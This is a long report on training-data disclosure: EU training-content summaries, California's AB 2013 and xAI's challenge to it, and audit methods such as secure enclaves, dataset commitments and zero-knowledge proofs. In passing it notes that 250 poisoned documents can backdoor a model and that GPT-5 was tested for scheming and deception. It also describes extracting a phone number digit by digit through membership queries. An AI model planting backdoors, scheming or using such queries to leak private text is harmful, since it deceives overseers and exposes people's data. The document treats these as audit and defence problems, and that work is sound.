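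Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a training-content summary must cover all training stages, from pre-training to post-training. It does not have to cover material that a model only looks up when answering a question, so a publisher deal limited to retrieval need not appear.

**Size.** The provider reports the amount of text in one of three bands. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. Images, audio and video have similar bands. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compares summaries he had collected by July 2026. SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion weights, is in the top band for text along with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Providers don't have to give the share of each source, so a reader can't tell whether licensed news makes up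 0.1% of the text or 30%.

The provider must name and link to each large public dataset, but can describe the rest in general terms. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data of its type (such as text or images). A developer that used 5 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name only those with more than 150 billion. This threshold is poorly suited to contamination audits, because even a large collection of practice questions would fall far below it.

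For private datasets licensed commercially from rightsholders or their representatives, the provider only has to confirm that it has such licences and tick the type of material, such as text or video. The Commission requires so little because rightsholders are parties to these licences. A newspaper that licenses its articles knows about its own deal, but auditors don't, and the people it interviewed may not.

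The rules are stricter for private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers. The provider must name the main ones if they are already publicly known, and otherwise describe their contents in general terms. It is unclear which rule would apply to the Spirit Airlines records. Google would only have to tick "yes" and "text" if they counted as licensed by the rightsholder, but it might have to name them if they counted as a private dataset from another third party, because the sale is public. The second rule seems closer to the template's wording, since Google bought the records rather than licensing them.

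**Crawled data.** The provider must describe its crawlers, the collection period and the kinds of sites it crawled. It must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them, or provide a way to get the list. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The AI Accountability Lab's finding that no provider names the specific sites it crawled therefore concerns a required field. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. This voluntary disclosure would tell the newspaper editor whether her website was scraped, but not whether a particular article was.

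The provider answers whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. If so, it describes those products and ticks the types of data. It doesn't have to state how many conversations it used or which user settings allowed this. Maynard reports that OpenAI and Meta answered "yes", while the teams behind Apertus, Bielik (a Polish model) and SmolLM3 answered "no". He adds that OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 refers to data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, not logs of interactions with the model. This distinction is hard to follow, since using ChatGPT means interacting with a model.

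The provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used to generate training data, and describe any other models it used for this. Auditors could use this to trace behaviour, because a model can pick up traits from the model that generated its training data. Commissioned human work, such as expert answers, belongs under "other sources". The provider describes it in a few sentences and does not have to name the supplier.

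On data processing, the template has fields for how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It has no field about test questions or duplicates in the training data, so a provider can complete it without revealing whether it checked for contamination. It also has no field about whether a data deal is exclusive.

### How five early summaries scored

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* graded the five summaries its researchers could find by January 2026. They broke the template into 242 points, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to more important points. Each summary received a transparency score for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score for how easy it was to access and understand.

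| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The better summaries mostly had small faults. SmolLM3's developers put information about synthetic data in the wrong field and published the summary as an interactive page that was hard to save. Bielik's developers referred readers to other documents for their list of public datasets. Microsoft left out whole sections of the template and answered a question about its use of public data by stating that it follows laws on personal information. The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft had intended the document as its EU summary.

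Bria's result is the most relevant to private deals. Its developer trained the model only on licensed data, and the summary scored 100% for both transparency and usefulness in the section on private sources. The researchers note that the template requires relatively little disclosure about such data. A summary can therefore get a perfect score without naming any licensor or giving an auditor any data to search.

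The grades are also weak evidence that the answers are true. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. But neither could use a summary alone to check a statement about data the developer keeps secret.

### Who has published a summary

The summaries are hard to count because providers publish them on their own sites and the EU has no central register. In July 2026, Maynard counted 11 models from seven providers: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Hugging Face, and the Swiss and Polish teams. He listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as missing. His count left out Bria, whose summary was online in January, and included Phi-4's document, which Microsoft may not have intended as a summary.

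The AI Accountability Lab found many more summaries as of the start of enforcement in August, assessing 39 and listing 20 as still missing. Some providers probably published just before the deadline, but the two counts may also have used different rules about which models to include. Anthropic, which Maynard listed as missing, has since published a summary for Claude Opus 5.

Maynard attributes most of the missing summaries to a grace period. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. For newer models, the summary is due when the model goes on sale. The grace period applies to individual models rather than companies, so it explains much less than Maynard suggests:

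- **Anthropic:** Maynard names Claude Fable 5, the company's flagship in July 2026, as a model without a summary. It was far too new for the grace period.
- **xAI:** Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the grace period could cover it. Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025, so it could not.
- **Mistral:** The grace period could cover the company's older models but not Mistral Large 3, which came out in December 2025.

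If a developer argues that a newer model is only an update of an older one, the Commission's rules let it limit the training-data summary to the data used for the update, but it must still publish one. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover the summary, so Mistral couldn't use it to avoid publishing one either. xAI declined to sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the law requires a summary whether or not a company signs.

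A more likely explanation is that companies faced no immediate penalty for missing the deadline. The duty began in August 2025, but the AI Office, which supervises these rules, could not enforce them for another year. Blankvoort and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that companies were taking advantage of this gap. The AI Office can now demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

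### What California's AB 2013 requires

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers systems released since January 2022, so older models have no grace period like the EU's. It also applies to companies that substantially modify another developer's system. Small companies and open-weight models have no general exemption, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Systems used only for security, operating aircraft or national defence are exempt.

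Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists 12 items that the summary must cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types
- how the datasets serve the purpose of the system
- whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
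- whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when the data was collected, and when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

As written, California's law requires more disclosure about private deals than the EU's rules do. Developers must give the "sources or owners" of their datasets, with no exception for licensed data. The law also covers data cleaning, which could include the removal of test questions. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to disclose whether a licence is exclusive.

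In practice, developers have revealed little. Goodwin found that OpenAI and Anthropic listed broad categories, such as public information, data from third-party partners and users, and synthetic data, but identified no specific datasets. Anthropic addressed each of the 12 items and disclosed that it uses its own web crawler. OpenAI's summary was shorter and did not explain how it collects public data. Shen and colleagues report that Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Google wrote that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which is true of almost any large collection of web text.

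These summaries may not give auditors enough detail. "Third-party partners" describes a kind of source but doesn't identify it. The law doesn't define "high-level summary", and as of January 2026, according to Goodwin, California had published no guidance on how much detail the law requires.

### Who can enforce AB 2013

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own and doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to act under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. Popular AI reports that the state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rules.

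Private lawsuits over nondisclosure look difficult. A newspaper would have to show that it lost money because the developer failed to disclose its training data, not just because the developer trained on its articles. Even if it won, it could get only a court order or its money back, not a penalty. Shen and colleagues expect copyright owners to prefer suing for copyright infringement.

Developers also have a reason to disclose as little as possible, because a detailed summary could help copyright owners sue them. At $2,500 per violation, penalties under AB 2013 would match Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers only after 600,000 violations. A developer with questionable data might reasonably risk a disclosure penalty rather than a copyright lawsuit.

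### The state of xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

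On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to temporarily block the law. According to CAIDP, he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments. On the free-speech argument, he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than political speech. The state's justice department said it "celebrates this key win" (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

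xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US. According to Popular AI, California told the court that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that transparency is "an important governmental interest". xAI repeated its argument that disclosure would help competitors.

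The appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The original case is on hold during the appeal, and developers still have to post summaries. Even if xAI wins the appeal, it would get only temporary protection, and the constitutional questions would remain open.

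xAI has already posted a summary of its own, which also names only broad groups of data. If that is enough to comply, the law has not forced xAI to reveal much. If it isn't, California will have to explain how much more detail it wants, which brings the dispute back to Judge Forrest's question.

### Three gaps in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws can fail in three ways. The required information may not serve the law's purpose (the specification gap), the requirement may go unenforced or the answers unchecked (the enforcement gap), or accurate answers may change nothing (the impact gap).

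#### The specification gap

AB 2013 does not require developers to tell a person whether they trained on her messages, only to state whether their datasets contain personal information. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to tell people why they collect personal data, but not to confirm that a particular message was used to train a particular model. Shen and colleagues write that no current policy requires developers to provide membership access, which would let people check whether specific data was used in training.

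The EU template also requires less detail than the AI Act itself suggests. The Act's introductory text suggests that providers list their main data collections, "such as large private or public databases or data archives". The template requires providers to name large public datasets but not archives licensed from rightsholders. This may be a deliberate compromise, since the Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but auditors have the fewest other sources of information about these licensed archives.

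#### The enforcement gap

Enforcement involves making developers publish a summary and checking that it is accurate. The EU is better equipped than California to make developers publish, because it has a standard template, a responsible office and large fines. Checking accuracy is harder for both. The AI Office can demand information from developers, but the Commission says it will not check whether they used particular works.

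A copyright case against Meta shows how difficult it is to check a training-data disclosure. In September 2026, Meta had to identify the magazines it had used for AI training and listed only nine issues from a 17-year period. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer that such a small number "seems rather fanciful to me". The list may be correct, but the judge and the plaintiffs had to question it without already knowing what was in Meta's data, and they had far more power to demand answers than someone reading a public summary.

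Food labelling has had a similar problem. Between 1998 and 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court orders over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes sued instead, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it accused Coca-Cola of making misleading claims about pomegranate juice. An AI developer would find it harder to challenge a competitor's training-data summary because it could not see the data. A licensor with records of the data it delivered might be in a better position, if its contract allows it to speak.

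#### The impact gap

Even an accurate and detailed summary may not change how developers behave. Most people will not read it, so Shen and colleagues want disclosures to serve journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can explain them to others. Customers also need alternatives, because those who object to training on user conversations could not switch if every capable model was trained that way.

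Companies may also change what they disclose instead of what they do. After the US began requiring labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because reporting too much was less risky for companies than reporting too little. AI developers can similarly write that their data "may include" copyrighted or personal material. This protects the developer if someone finds such material, but it doesn't help readers distinguish a model trained on a few stray emails from one trained on a failed company's entire archive.

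Shen and colleagues recommend that each law focus on a clear goal, use a standard format and support the people who can interpret the results. Auditors would probably benefit more from a few additional questions than from narrower size bands. For each group of private datasets, a developer could state how it searched for test questions, how many passes it made over the data, and at which stages of training it used the data. The datasheet for the newspaper's interviews suggests that developers could often answer without identifying the seller.

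### What auditors can learn from each disclosure

According to Blankvoort, a list of sources is most useful for assessing rights, and the exact data mixture is most useful for theoretical evaluation. The EU and California require disclosure of parts of a source list, but not the exact mixture, the full filtering method or the data itself. The table compares their rules with a fully completed voluntary datasheet for a private archive.

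| Audit task | Complete voluntary datasheet | EU training-content summary | California AB 2013 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting contamination | The result of the developer's search for test questions, which outsiders can't check | Names of large public datasets to search, but nothing about test questions in private data | Whether the developer cleaned the data and why, which may or may not mention test questions |
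| Measuring memorization | The number of copies and passes, which helps estimate the risk, but no text for testing | Whether the developer used licensed or user data, but not how often it repeated the data | Whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material |
| Tracing behaviour to data | The archive's origin, contents and training stages | Crawled domains, if the provider lists them, and the models that generated synthetic data | Broad source categories, and whether the developer used synthetic data |
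| Replicating training | Enough detail to look for a similar archive, but not the archive itself | Links to large public datasets, without the proportions or filtering method | Approximate amounts and dates, without the proportions or a full recipe |

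## How auditors can query private data without receiving a copy

Auditors can't check most of what a training-data summary says, but they may not need a copy of the data to check it. They could send a question to the computer that stores the data and get back only the answer. Researchers have tried this with remote queries that the data holder reviews and runs, with secure enclaves, and with cryptographic proofs. These methods can keep private text from an auditor, but nobody has yet used them to show that a frontier developer made all of its training data available to search.

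### The EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstration

In 2024, OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains open language models, let an outside evaluator search a training dataset without seeing it. OpenMined lists its account of the project under October 31, 2024, and the code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), went online the same day. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the process, which used the organisation's PySyft software:

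1. EleutherAI, which held the data, supplied mock data with the same structure as the real documents but none of their content.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program, and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. EleutherAI's server ran the approved program on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, but not the documents.

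The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless biological agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The program scored documents by TF-IDF, which gives a document a high score for a word if the document uses the word often and few other documents contain it.

The dataset had more than 200,000 documents. They came from two public collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca, and from a private set that the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) provided because its documents often mentioned the three agents. Most of the dataset was ordinary web text, and it was not a frontier developer's corpus.

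The team knew which documents were relevant, so it could measure the search's precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the search returned).

| Search term | Precision | Recall | Part of the dataset that the search returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.03% |
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

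The search for "RSV" returned about 60 documents, or 0.03% of 200,000. Only about seven of them were relevant, and the search missed four or five other relevant ones. EleutherAI suggests that "subtilis" did better because people write it in fewer ways.

These errors come from a simple search method, and a search by meaning might have done better. But remote access makes such errors harder to notice, because an evaluator who can't read the results can't see that nine out of ten are irrelevant. In a real audit, nobody would have a list of the right answers either. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before they submit it, which an auditor could do on a public dataset such as Olmo 3's.

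### What a secure enclave adds

The evaluator in this demonstration had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the promised data and report the true result. OpenMined left that problem to future work, though a secure enclave solves part of it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave keeps data private and lets each party check what software it runs. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key. When an enclave starts, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the software in the enclave. Each party compares this hash with the one it expects before sending any data. If the software is open source and builds the same way every time, anyone can calculate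 the expected hash, and changing a single line would produce a different one.

The software must also have no way to send data out, because a valid signature doesn't stop a program from leaking data. Anyone who wanted to read the data would then have to find a flaw in the hardware or get the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer to collude.

In late 2024, OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in the GPT-2 trial mentioned earlier. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used only five rows of the biology dataset and one of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

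The first test with real secrets came in 2026, when outside groups used confidential prompts to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, August 2026). The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts. The model ran on a single H100.

The evaluators still had to trust Google quite a lot. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system. A Google service signed and verified the report on the software, and Google also owned the cloud. *Double Blind Evals*, most of whose contributors work at Google or OpenMined, discloses these weaknesses and leaves them to future work.

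Both enclave trials tested a model, not its training data, but the same design could work for a contamination audit. The developer would load its training data, the auditor would load an unpublished test, and the agreed program would release only the number of matches. Neither side would see what the other loaded, whereas sending the test questions through an ordinary API would reveal them to the developer.

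### Committing to a dataset

An enclave can show which program ran, but not whether the developer loaded the right files. Cryptographic methods start by committing the developer to one dataset. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and finding two texts with the same hash is infeasible. A developer that publishes a hash of its dataset during training therefore can't swap the dataset before an audit without being detected.

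A developer can commit to a billion documents by hashing each one, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until a single value remains, which it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a document belongs to the set, the developer needs to provide only the document and about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. The auditor uses the document and hashes to recalculate the published value. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests such a tree so that a developer can reveal only the documents an auditor needs.

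The developer could instead publish all the document hashes, which would take up about 32 gigabytes for a billion documents. The newspaper editor could then hash her article and look it up without asking anyone. But a stranger could also use the list to confirm a guess about a short private message, unless the developer mixed a secret random value into each hash. If the developer had removed the article's headline before training, the editor's hash would not match.

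### Checking that the model came from that dataset

A commitment alone doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data. Choi and colleagues propose a way to check, in which the developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and the versions of the model saved during training. The developer must first calculate a number, called a seed, from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

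Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, so changing one character in one document changes both. Without this rule, a dishonest developer could look for a false dataset that leads to the same final weights, for instance by arranging documents to push the weights in a chosen direction.

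The auditor then checks whether the saved versions fit that order. Models predict a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a saved version W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = (average error on unseen text) − (error on d).

On average, M should be highest in the version saved right after the model trained on d. If the developer claims to have used certain documents in the tenth stretch of training, but M doesn't peak there, the claim is probably false. Running these tests on 1% of the data costs about 1.3% as much as the original training, or roughly $36,000 for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. The auditor can also repeat suspicious stretches of training and compare the resulting weights, but this costs more and needs suitable hardware.

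Choi and colleagues tested their method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also confirmed the memorization pattern in published models with up to 1 billion weights. The tests exposed invented model versions and could flag data that the developer falsely claimed to have used.

Undisclosed data is harder to detect, because an auditor can't calculate M for a document she doesn't know about. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to web text, repeating a stretch of training revealed it. But they acknowledge that this method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. It would almost certainly miss the 250 harmful documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the earlier experiments. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which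 much of the data is generated during training.

### Proving an audit result without showing the data

Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to later work. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, address it with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation on hidden inputs gave a stated result without revealing the inputs. Their system, ZKAudit, has two stages:

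1. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the final weights, and a proof that training on the data produced those weights.
2. An auditor proposes a function, such as a check for images that resemble a photographer's work. The developer runs it on the same data and weights, then publishes the result with a second proof.

Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one is slow. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. A copyright check of 1,020 flower pictures cost $108, or about 10 cents per picture. At that price, checking a billion documents would cost more than $100 million, and the developer would also have to prove the training. An audit of how a small film recommender would behave under different conditions cost $8,456 because it required proving the training twice.

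Later systems handle much larger models, but mostly because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove how well a model predicts text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, producing the proof took an estimated 131 seconds. The estimate adds up timings of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof would probably take longer. The proof would not show which data the developer used. But it could help with memorization and membership tests when an API withholds token probabilities, because the auditor could trust the developer's figure for how well the model predicts the text.

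*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that links a fine-tuned language model and one of its answers to a committed dataset. Because the method starts from an existing base model, the proof doesn't cover that model's pre-training data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as still requiring too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights, even to show that a model produced a particular output.

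The table compares the largest tests and their costs. It includes Kaizen, an earlier proof of training that Liang and colleagues use for comparison.

| Method | What it establishes | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The declared data probably produced the model, apart from small additions | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any retraining |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The committed data produced the model, and an audit result is correct | 3.5 million weights | Up to 328 seconds per image in each training step, plus the audit |
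| Kaizen | The committed data produced the model | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per training step |
| Liang and colleagues | How well a committed model predicts a chosen text | 13 billion weights | About 131 seconds, plus a one-off commitment to the weights |
| Enclave pilot with Google | Agreed software tested a hidden model on hidden prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5% extra computing, plus legal and code review |

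### Whether the data shown is all the data used

Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, including a failed company's emails, and lets an auditor remotely query everything except the emails. Every answer could be accurate, and the auditor still could not detect the omission. An enclave could include a hash of the loaded files in its signed report, which would let the auditor detect any changes to them between queries. But unless the model had also been trained in an enclave, the report could not confirm that those files were the training data.

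Choi and colleagues' method might reveal the missing emails if they made up a large share of one stretch of training. ZKAudit gives the strongest guarantee, because the developer couldn't produce a valid proof of training if it left documents out, but no one has come close to running it on a frontier model.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the text used to train the model. If the developer had another model turn private emails into practice questions and trained only on the questions, the committed dataset would be complete without containing any of the emails. The auditor would need records of how the developer made the questions.

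For now, auditors can search the training data for documents that should be in it. A newspaper that licensed 10,000 interviews could give an auditor 100 of them to search for. If the search found none, the developer would have to show that it had filtered them all out or never used the archive. This works only for sources that the auditor already knows about. Brundage and colleagues define several levels of assurance, and they expect auditors to be able to rule out serious deception only at the highest, which is not yet feasible.

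### Refused queries

The data holder can refuse a query under almost all of these methods. In OpenMined's system, the holder reviews the code. In an enclave, both sides must approve the computation. In ZKAudit, the developer must run the auditor's function and produce the proof, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might not take part if the function would reveal the training data. Choi and colleagues' method avoids repeated refusals, but only because the developer hands over everything at the start.

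Developers are sometimes right to refuse to run an auditor's program. A program described as counting news articles could copy them into its output, so someone has to read the code before it runs. But a developer could use the same review to block a search that might embarrass it, or offer a random sample instead, which would be of little use for finding rare documents.

The developer and auditor could agree in advance that the developer will answer any membership query automatically, up to a daily limit, and that the auditor may publish the number and type of queries the developer refuses. Software can enforce these terms, but only if the developer agrees to them.

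### Answers that leak private text

Answers to an auditor's queries can reveal what private documents contain even if she never sees them. For example, an auditor who can ask whether a phrase occurs anywhere in a company's emails could find the ten-digit phone number of a mechanic named Daniel. She would ask about "call Daniel on 0", then "call Daniel on 1", and so on until she got a yes, then move on to the next digit. She would need at most 100 questions, compared with up to 10 billion if she had to guess the whole number at once.

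Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor enclaves prevent an answer from revealing private data. Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the answer itself. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that each side could hide parts of its code if the enclave ensures that those parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out. That stops secret copying but doesn't stop both sides from agreeing to release an answer that reveals private data.

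EleutherAI had people check the results before releasing them. This works for a few dozen documents, but it also lets the data holder remove an embarrassing finding. A developer could instead limit the number of questions, refuse searches for short phrases, or report small counts only as "fewer than ten".

Another option is differential privacy, one of the techniques Beers and Toner list among OpenMined's tools. It adds random noise to each answer so that no single person's data changes the answer much. The noise would barely change an estimate that 3% of the documents are emails. But if the noise is typically around ten documents, an auditor can't tell whether a test question appears once or not at all. Many contamination and copyright audits look for individual documents, which differential privacy is designed to hide.

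### Scaling to trillions of tokens

If the average document had 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's training text would contain at least 10 billion documents, about 50,000 times as many as in the EleutherAI demonstration. Searching them mainly takes computing power, but reviewing the results is harder. If a search for "RSV" again returned 0.03% of the documents, and 11% of those were relevant, it would return about 2.7 million irrelevant ones. The share of relevant results would probably be even lower, because the demonstration's dataset contained unusually many relevant documents.

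Enclaves are probably better suited to searching training data than to running the largest models. *Double Blind Evals* says that frontier models will need clusters of enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype, noted that the technology did not yet support several graphics processors at once. A text search, by contrast, can run on ordinary processors, and each machine can search its own part of the data while exchanging little with the others.

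People may be a bigger constraint than hardware. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

Proofs are much further from working at the necessary scale. Choi and colleagues' experiment used less than a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's data. The resources their method needs grow roughly in proportion to the training run, so it could plausibly scale if a developer agreed to store what it requires. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would need to become many orders of magnitude more efficient. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where people want to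 rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware.

### When a membership query is enough

Membership queries are the easiest to automate and review because the auditor sends only a text and receives a yes or no. But for many audit questions, the auditor needs to write a custom program.

| Audit question | Is a membership query enough? |
|---|---|
| Are these exact test questions in the data? | Yes, with one query per question |
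| Are there reworded or translated copies of them? | No, a program has to compare texts by meaning, and someone has to judge the closest matches |
| Did the developer use this article or chat? | Yes, if its wording is unchanged |
| How likely is the model to have memorized it? | No, a program has to count copies and near-copies and find out when the model trained on them |
| Did a filter remove hazardous papers? | Only for papers the auditor can name |
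| Which documents caused this behaviour? | No, a phrase search can suggest candidates, but attribution needs the data and the weights together |

An auditor who can run arbitrary code could also measure memorization of text that no outsider has read. Suppose Google has trained a model on Spirit Airlines' emails. An enclave could hold the model, the emails and the auditor's program. The program would run the standard 50-token memorization test on 10,000 random emails and count the exact matches, then do the same with similar emails that Google had kept out of training. The auditor would receive only the two counts.

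Neither enclave trial attempted this, and the enclave would have to be large enough to run the model. But the program would be short, and Google would need to review it only once. Other auditors could then reuse it on other archives. They could also reuse the search code that Spiesberger and colleagues published for finding reworded test questions.

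## Who is allowed to inspect training data, and on what terms

Nearly every method of querying private data depends on the developer agreeing to take part. Outsiders currently gain access to AI companies when the company invites them, a regulator demands information, or a court orders it. The clearest examples of outsiders searching a frontier developer's training data come from lawsuits. The table compares these routes with two schemes from other fields that give researchers access to confidential data.

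| Route | Does it reach training data? | Who chooses the inspector? | Who can hold findings back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside a company | Only if the agreement covers it | The company and the evaluator | The company, within the limits of the agreement |
| EU AI Office | Information about the data, yes; the dataset itself, unclear | The European Commission | The Commission, which has to protect business secrets |
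| Lawsuit | Yes, if it is relevant to the claim | Each side hires its own experts | The court, through a protective order |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platforms' data, but not usually a model's training data | A national regulator approves researchers who apply | The regulator can restrict the data, but researchers must publish their results |
| US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers | Government data only | The agency approves researchers who apply | The agency, to protect confidentiality |

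### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. Unlike METR, which Anthropic invited, US bank examiners work for a government agency, and the bank can't choose or remove them.

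Employee-like access does not necessarily let METR search the training data. An engineer who cleans pre-training text can open files that a colleague who tests finished models may never need. Also, if a newspaper's licensing contract lets only the developer's employees and contractors handle its archive, an evaluator with an employee's login may still not count as either.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop tools for studying how models work. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo has already proposed inspecting the data used between two versions of a model, and it could try this under its agreement if the scope includes training records.

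Earlier outside assessments focused on models. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside testers assessed the model's ability to work alone for long periods, scheme, deceive, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Testing an early version can show when a behaviour appeared, but evaluators need the training data from that period to look for the cause.

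For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies approved what METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. With a similar statement in a data audit, readers could tell whether the developer had removed only a supplier's name or the main evidence.

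METR also sometimes sees material that the public can't. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rely on non-public evidence.

Even narrow rights to redact can remove a lot of evidence. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A developer could make the same argument about where it buys its data. An evaluator might then be able to publish that a purchased archive contained test questions, but not which archive it was or how many questions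 it contained.

### Assurance levels and security risks

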